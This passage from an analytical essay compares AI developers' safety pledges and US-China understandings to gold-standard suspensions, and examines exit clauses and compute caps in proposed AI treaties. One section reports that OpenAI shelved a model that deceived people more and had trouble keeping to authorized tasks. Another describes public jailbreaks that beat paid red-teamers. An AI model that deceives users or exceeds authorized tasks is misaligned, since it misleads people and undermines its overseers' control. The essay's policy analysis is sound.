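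Under the 2025 policy, the same finding would probably have forced Anthropic to pause or publicly use the exception. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used the threshold in version 3.0 to measure the highest level of its old research scale, and Karnofsky says that crossing that level would have required a pause or slowdown. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic revised the definition in April and July. Anthropic might also have resisted such a finding if it had required a pause. The November declaration somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company will admit more when the consequences are milder. The share sale may also explain the declaration, since companies selling shares have to warn investors about serious risks.

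### Suspension, devaluation or exit

The rewrite differed from a suspension because, by Anthropic's own account, no trigger had occurred, and it set no date or condition for restoring the unilateral pause. Anthropic acted like a government that gave up the old parity in peacetime because it expected a war. It published the new wording in full with its reasons, so anyone could see the change. But the facts it gave as justification, such as the state of its competitors' safeguards and the ambiguity of its own tests, were much harder to check.

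Little bound Anthropic to return to its promise to pause. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Sweden's gold laws before 1914 were much harder to change.

The damage Anthropic suffered by abandoning its promise is difficult to measure, because such promises have no equivalent of a bond yield. Anthropic lost some trust, as Williams and Freund report, but investors did not obviously punish it. Its prospectus of 17 November, *S-1/A-3* (2026), describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Governments that devalued had to deal with the lenders they had hurt the next time they borrowed, but the pause mostly protected members of the public, who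 do not lend Anthropic money and may not use its products.

Keeping the promise had meanwhile become much more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion in computing commitments and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic must use AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals. A long pause would undermine that plan.

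The closest parallel is therefore a devaluation, like the French return to gold at a fifth of the old value. Anthropic still has real obligations, including the level 3 safeguards and the reports, and it might yet delay a model if it were clearly ahead. But it has dropped its original promise to pause whatever its competitors did, which in substance is an exit. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* linked slower development to coordination, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for. Only governments could make that coordination binding on every developer.

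### OpenAI's clause and a shelved model

OpenAI adopted a competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

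OpenAI's clause is closer to the gold standard's escape clause than Anthropic's current policy is. Its safeguards apply until a competitor's release triggers the exception, and OpenAI has to say when it uses the exception. But if a rival were careless enough, OpenAI could lower its standards a great deal. OpenAI's clause also contained no promise to restore them afterwards.

OpenAI has shown some restraint without any competitor's agreement. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

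The decision is evidence that a leading developer will hold back a finished model during a close race. But OpenAI was making a judgement about one release, not keeping a promise to stop development. It also had some commercial reason to delay, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product. The delay was short too, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's old upper safety levels might have required a pause of years, and he doubts that any leading company would accept a significant pause alone.

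## What the United States and China have promised each other on AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both made their restraints depend on what competitors do. Some of those competitors are in China, where neither company can bind anyone, though governments could try. Between November 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced several understandings on AI, covering human control of weapons and ways for the two sides to talk. None limits the computing power or the abilities of the models that either country may build.

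### From Lima to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the earliest of these understandings in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a line in each government's account of the meeting and had no legal force. It was also easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to launch warheads. But a government could later be tempted to break the commitment if it feared that an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, because it might then want a system that would fire back without them.

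Talks on AI between the two countries' leaders resumed under Donald Trump, Biden's successor. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university. Trump confirmed on the flight home that they had discussed guardrails for AI, but TNW (2026) reported that no signed text appeared. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

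### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington in late September. On the 24th, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). As the visit ended, the two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives each side's published wording.

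| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
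| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name for AI of every kind, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far more able than people. The Chinese text, published within a day, still used "AI". The name itself hardly matters, but the two governments had already published different accounts of what they had agreed. In 1890, by contrast, France and Britain had no doubt that they meant the same thing by an ounce of gold.

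The word "next" in both texts implies that talks had already begun. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams had discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the summit. Berkowitz writes that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, focused on the incident channel that weekend.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported in the middle of that month that the public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces,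 according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). China's one-page statement gave few details of the memorandum either.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also said American and Chinese interests would "not always coincide". ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow AI development.

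It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. On November 17, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come, and the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting two days later does not mention a session. Perhaps the governments counted the leaders' conversation as the session.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. That day Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Trump described only a shared opinion, though BigGo Finance calls it an agreement to establish guardrails. The article also quotes him as refusing, the same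 day, to allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave a more definite account on CNBC the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement broadly as meaning that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described it more narrowly, as meaning that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

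If a general ordered an air campaign and software then chose each target without human approval, that would break the broader promise but keep the narrower one, because a person launched the operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so an officer who spent two seconds approving a list of targets might count as involved.

China's published account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words in Washington in September. The account does record one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements.

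Bessent may still be right despite the omission. Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover what Bessent described, and Xi may have accepted the point in conversation without wanting to publish it. But it is hard to hold anyone to an unpublished promise, and the only detailed description of this one comes from an American official. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had yet explained how the understanding would work.

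### Keeping the lead

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. He added that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were building their own chip industry, which he guessed was many years behind.

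The only hard limit on computing power between the two countries is therefore the chip controls that the United States imposes on China. They are meant to preserve the American lead, which Bessent called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said people were using in cyberattacks. The menu of the White House website, including on the page for The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the president's top priorities. In September, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

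Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that keeping a person in charge of launching an attack does not slow anyone's research. But if AI comes to make military decisions much faster than people can, the side that waits for a human will be at a disadvantage, so keeping the promise will affect the competition.

Chinese commentators expected the controls to tighten well before they did. In the summer, Asia Times (2026) reported that these commentators thought Washington had proposed talks because it feared losing the race, and that further curbs would only push Chinese firms to supply themselves. Anyone who thinks this is likely to see an American proposal for mutual restraint as another way to keep China behind. American companies have a similar fear about China. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown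 in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

### Little yet to suspend

When a government suspended gold payments, it stopped doing something specific, and anyone holding a banknote could tell. It is harder to say what would count as suspending the promises Washington and Beijing have made. The published texts set no meeting schedule after November and no time limit for replies, so either government could miss a meeting of the dialogue or leave a message unanswered without breaking any stated duty.

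The word "incident" comes closest to a trigger, but an incident would only start a conversation, not excuse anyone from a restraint. The military understanding is a restraint of a sort, and it has no stated exception, though an emergency could easily call for one. If an AI system were defending a power grid against an attack that changed every few seconds, its operators might want it to strike back at the attacker's computers without asking them first. Allowing that would breach the broader version of the promise, and nobody has said whether the emergency would excuse it.

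Compliance would be very difficult to check. A missile strike looks the same from outside whether officers debated it for an hour or a machine ordered it, and the proof would lie in military records that neither country would show the other. The promise about nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Fear of losing their reputation did much to keep central banks to their word, but it would have less effect here because a government could break either promise secretly.

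Neither government is obliged to return to these understandings if it stops observing them. An American president could drop the Lima or Shenzhen understanding without asking Congress, or simply stop mentioning it, whereas British ministers after 1797 would have had to ask Parliament before abandoning the old gold price. The understandings also never fixed a quantity, so there are no exact terms to restore. Several researchers have proposed binding limits on computing power, which would fix one, but neither government has accepted them.

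Governments can hardly be caught breaking vague promises, so these promises rarely provoke the kind of public breakdown that followed 1931. They may last a long time for that reason, but a rival could learn very little from their survival about whether a more demanding promise would last.

### Whether a channel matters without a limit

The best argument for the incident channel is that an AI emergency, like a banking panic, would be harder for outsiders to verify than a war. If a model running in an American data centre broke into Chinese hospital networks, officials in Beijing would see an attack from the United States and have to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

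A warning from Washington could help them, depending on how far they trusted it. Suppose, for illustration, that before any message Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning nine times in ten after a real accident, and would send a false one with probability f after a deliberate attack. Once the warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

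0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8 × 0.9)

If f is 0.1, the chance falls to about 3 percent. If f is 0.5, it falls only to 12 percent. If f is 0.9, Washington would lie as readily as it would tell the truth, so the chance stays at 20 percent and the channel is useless. With f at 0.1, hearing nothing would raise the chance to 69 percent, so a government that had a working channel and failed to use it after a real accident would look guilty.

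The same reasoning applies to a country that one day has to suspend a real limit on AI. Its rival would need to hear the reason quickly, from people it already knew, to have any chance of telling an emergency from an excuse. The two could not count on a family connection like the one that brought the Bank of England French gold in 1890. Similarly, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in comments on the September summit that he sees the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability last longer than the good relations between two leaders.

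Sceptics can reply that a dishonest government can use the channel as easily as an honest one. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The other analysts ABC News consulted expected modest steps at most. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford University, had described the promise of the channels announced in May as "uncertain".

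The sceptics' stronger argument is that channels tend to close when relations are worst. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several regular talks between the two countries' armed forces. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the defence ministers. In both cases China treated contact as a favour it could withdraw to show displeasure. An AI channel could be closed for the same reason unless both governments agreed beforehand to keep it open in a dispute.

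I think the channel is worth having, though it is not a restraint and does little to show that either side would accept one. It would be more useful if both governments reported small accidents through it in quiet times, because a record of true warnings would lower f. But they would have to admit failures to a rival, and Trump and Bessent have both said that the United States must stay ahead of China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreed definition of an incident, or a named office on each side to answer the calls, would be a bigger step than another statement about human control.

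## Exit clauses in proposed treaties to cap AI computing power

Two proposed treaties would bind the United States and China to a limit on computing power, but they differ sharply on how a country could leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would keep the limit in force indefinitely and make a departing country give up its AI chips. MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year term and would let a country leave on four months' notice.

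### The cap in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Developers could keep running those models, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to them.

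A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. The developer would have to show its training code and data to the coalition's technical body, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing before the run began. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds for international regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

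### Counting chips

The draft relies on the fact that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban.

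Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. To move chips, they would have to give two weeks' notice and get the technical body's approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. There they would use cameras and measure power and network traffic to check that nobody was training a banned model, and could rerun a sample of the declared work. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

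The 120-day deadline in the treaty text looks optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues allow up to two years to find the smallest covered clusters. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone linked 100,000 of them, the cluster could reach the cap in under three hours.

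### Penalties and vetoes

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days, and could then request an inspection of the suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have their own satellites and spies, and the draft offers asylum to people who report violations.

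The Council could respond to a violation by ordering extra monitoring, making the offender give up chips, or calling for sanctions, but these decisions would also need consensus. The draft therefore lets members act alone. If a member had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to try milder measures first, unless time was short. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

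The threat of an attack on its data centres might deter a small country. But attacking an American or Chinese data centre would risk war between nuclear powers, so the threat is least believable against the two countries that could most easily break the treaty.

### Leaving the MIRI treaty

The MIRI treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but that learning to control superintelligence could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the cap but leave the details open. The conditions include a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe and an international project to develop AI under monitoring.

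Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its covered chips and advanced chip-making machinery to places the Council approved or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. They want leaving to be this hard because one country's departure could lead others to follow. They point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention but leave out stronger measures, such as switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's data centres.

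A government facing an emergency would be unlikely to use this clause. Suppose the United States learned that a country outside the treaty was close to building superintelligence. To leave lawfully, it would have to spend a year giving up the chips it would need to catch up, but it could keep them if it broke the treaty in secret. A frightened government would probably cheat, and the other members would lose the year's warning the clause was meant to give them.

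Scher and colleagues would reply that members should stop such a project instead of racing it, which the draft authorises them to do. But the draft has no equivalent of the gold standard's escape clause. A country that had shipped away or disabled its chips could rejoin the treaty but could not easily return to its former position.

### Finke's five-year term

Finke borrows the idea of a compute cap from Scher and colleagues but sets no figure for it and adds no inspections or penalties of his own. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some countries with weaker AI industries stay out, and that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. A country that broke the agreement might face sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, but its main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. Concern for reputation was also much of the reason countries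 kept their commitments under the gold standard.

During the five years, a new international body would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. The signatories would then vote on the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end. Finke adapts this plan from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before agreeing on any limits. The limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be worked out later.

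He uses four criteria, in order of importance, to grade several conditions for ending a cap: how accurately the condition tracks the danger, how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can check it, and whether earlier treaties have used it. A fixed date is easy to check and has good precedents, but scores low on accuracy. Progress in safety research scores high on accuracy, but researchers do not yet agree on how to measure that progress, so a fixed date serves mainly to gain time.

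Finke describes an experiment that shows how easily a safety test can mislead. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised the cap after the first result would have raised it too soon. Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet the literal terms of any condition. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one.

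The five-year term also makes it easy for the cap to lapse. Under Finke's plan, the cap expires unless the signatories agree on new terms or an extension, so a country that wants to race only has to refuse. After 1797, by contrast, British law suspended gold payments until a stated date, so the Bank would have had to resume payment if Parliament had done nothing. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide if unanimity looks unlikely. He also warns that developers who expect the agreement to end would spend its last years preparing to expand.

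### Why four months

Finke chose the notice period by imagining a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and has begun building a data centre for them. The fastest completion of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months. A signatory that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free of the cap by the time that country could start training. Among 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites, about 28 percent had notice periods at least this short.

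The calculation assumes that a government spots the construction immediately. If it noticed two months late, it would still be bound for two months after the rival's data centre opened. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall. The right notice period also depends on the size of the cap, since the fastest plan for a much larger, gigawatt data centre takes 12 months.

A short notice period helps signatories respond to outsiders but leaves them more vulnerable to one another. If China or the United States had secretly prepared a large training run, four months would give the other little time to respond. The two designs reflect different views of who is likely to break out. MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all advanced chip production, so outsiders could not build competitive systems, and outsiders' existing chips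 would wear out. Finke assumes that an outsider could catch up, and says he would not include a withdrawal clause if that were impossible.

### How countries have left arms treaties

Finke surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties, several of which limited weapons by number or size, as a compute cap would limit training.

| Treaty | Duration | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
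| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), on warships | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), on the spread of nuclear weapons | 25 years at first, and unlimited since 1995 | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003 |
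| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), on missile defences | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010), on long-range nuclear weapons | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

In the last three treaties, a country may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to state its reasons, but no court or committee has to accept them. The clause is therefore closer to the undefined "fundamental disequilibrium" of Bretton Woods than to the gold standard's wartime trigger.

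Both countries that used the clause gave reasons that other governments disputed or could not check. When President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal from the missile treaty in December 2001, he cited the danger of attacks by terrorists and hostile states, but did not accuse Russia, the other party, of cheating. North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

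An AI treaty with the same supreme-interests exit clause, such as the MIRI draft, would have a worse problem, because any government under pressure to race ahead could say that its supreme interests were at risk without showing that anyone had broken the cap.

Few countries have used these clauses, and Finke found no other withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty among its roughly 190 members. That is weak evidence that the clauses hold treaties together, because some of the countries most likely to leave (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined. A country can also stay in a treaty and cheat. No member has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had violated it.

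Finke thinks the Washington treaty was relatively successful, and cites it as a reason to omit the withdrawal clause when outsiders pose no threat. Countries could not leave the treaty for about 14 years, and after that they could do so without giving a reason. But several parties broke its limits or evaded their purpose before it ended, and Japan gave notice in time to leave on the earliest date allowed. The long minimum term delayed open withdrawal but did not ensure that countries obeyed the limits.

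Russia's suspension of its participation in New START is the nearest parallel to a suspension of gold payments. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension, but Russia alleged American violations. It said it would keep to the limits on weapons but refused inspections, which left other governments with fewer means to check that promise. The treaty expired before Russia resumed full participation.

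The gold standard let countries suspend their commitments in wartime, but under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country that gives notice of withdrawal while it is fighting remains bound until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to stop countries from leaving when they would be most tempted to use a nuclear weapon. No nuclear-armed country has joined, so it is unknown whether such a rule would hold.

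### How a fixed cap loosens

A gold parity fixed a weight of metal, and an ounce of gold in 1931 was the same as an ounce in 1821. But developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 38 tests on 179 models into a single capability score, C, and related it to the computing power used in training, F:

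C = k · log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with computing power, and b is the quality of the training methods. The average k is 0.168, and b has risen by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing power a developer needs to reach a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

By the same estimates, a cap without any limit on research would slow progress by a little under half. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year from more computing power and better methods together. Under a cap, better methods alone would still add about 0.3. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and its GPT-5 scored 2.65. An advance of that size would take about three and a half years under a cap, compared with about two at the uncapped pace.

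Suppose countries adopted a cap of 10²⁴ operations today. For later years, the table gives the computing power that today's methods would need to match a run at the cap.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until it matches 10²⁶ operations today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
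| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 years |

The slowest rate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the computing power needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, from earlier work on language models. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, or ninefold when they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

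In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms, which is a reason to take the last column seriously. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates had usually been too high. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would allow models this capable in under three years. Under Finke's plan, the signatories would meet after five years to decide whether to relax the cap, and by then better methods would have made the same amount of computing several thousand times more effective.

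These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly fall range from no change to 50-fold, because they could estimate k from only three families of models. They also warn that the rate may vary with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a method saves three-quarters of the computing power at 10²⁵ operations but only a tenth at 10²⁰. Developers held to small runs would then gain less than the table suggests. Progress can also come in jumps, which would give inspectors less warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

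Better training methods also make cheating easier. At the sixfold rate, a model that 16 H100s would take two years to train at the start would take them about four months after one year and under four days after three. Davidson's point suggests that training time would fall more slowly for a cluster this small, but the draft's allowance for small clusters works only if it falls much more slowly.

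Kaplan's figure prompted a similar worry on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user called it bad news for treaties that depend on checking computing power, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its 2026 models, so the largest may have used more. Scher and colleagues' figures support the worry. On their assumptions, 10,000 H100s, about the smallest data centre they expect intelligence services to find reliably, would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. A cluster half that size would need about eight months.

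### Keeping the cap tight

One remedy is to stop research that makes training more efficient. The MIRI draft bans work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because otherwise the cap would eventually have to cover home computers. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be critical.

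The ban is harder to check than the cap, because a few people can test an idea on a small cluster. Checking it has also become harder since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025 they thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so the draft lets countries keep running them. By November 2026, Anthropic had declared that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Interviews would reveal little about research that AI agents did inside an approved data centre.

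The other remedy is to lower the cap regularly. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for governments to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and another for a review every couple of months. At the sixfold rate, governments would have to cut the cap by 83 percent at each yearly review, or by 26 percent at each two-monthly review, to keep the permitted capability the same. Each cut would ban training runs that had previously been legal.

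In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. Scher and colleagues value the veto because it would stop either country from loosening the cap alone. But a cap on computing power becomes looser over time even if nobody changes it, so whenever the two countries disagreed about lowering it, the one that wanted more freedom would prevail.

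### Compute caps and capability thresholds as triggers

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do. They chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas an inspector can calculate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they will be used. If a developer books 1,000 H100s for a month, the inspector knows before training starts that the run could exceed 10²⁴ operations, because the chips could perform that many in about 12 days.

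Capability tests come later and take longer. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind in which beginners try to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a question can alter a model's score considerably, and that no one can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still not be enough help to a beginner.

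Progress in ability is hard to measure. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount, as degrees on a thermometer do. Negotiators who proposed a treaty threshold of 3 points on Ho and colleagues' scale would have to defend the choice of tests behind the scale, and each country would prefer the tests on which its own models scored low.

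Evidence about an AI developer can be hard to interpret even when the developer cooperates. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, METR's researchers saw confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to weigh it. American and Chinese officials would start with less access to evidence and less trust in each other.

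These differences matter most if a treaty lets a country suspend the cap when a rival breaks it. If inspectors found records of a Chinese training run of 10²⁵ operations, the United States could show them to other members, and China would have to dispute the facts. If the treaty instead banned models able to automate AI research, and American officials believed a Chinese model could do so, China could deny it in good faith because the answer would depend on the tests. As a trigger for suspension, a breach of the compute cap would be more like a war, and a breach of the capability threshold more like a bank panic.

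The compute trigger has the opposite weakness, because it may not apply when the danger is real. A country could obey the cap for years while its models became as capable as those the cap was meant to prevent. Its rivals would see the danger growing but have no breach to cite, and might leave under the supreme interests clause.

Finke considers capability limits as an alternative, for example a ban on AI that can copy itself without help, carry out advanced cyberattacks or do a large share of today's office work. If such limits tracked the danger accurately, the treaty would not need a separate process for relaxing them. He prefers a compute cap for now because nobody can yet define these abilities without leaving loopholes for a determined company, and governments would disagree about which ones were too valuable to ban.

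The MIRI draft partly combines a compute cap with model testing. The technical body could test models trained under the cap and use the results to decide whether to lower it. This is a sensible use of imperfect tests, since an error would make the cap somewhat too high or too low but would not by itself amount to an accusation of cheating. However, a change based on the tests could last longer than 30 days only if both the United States and China agreed.

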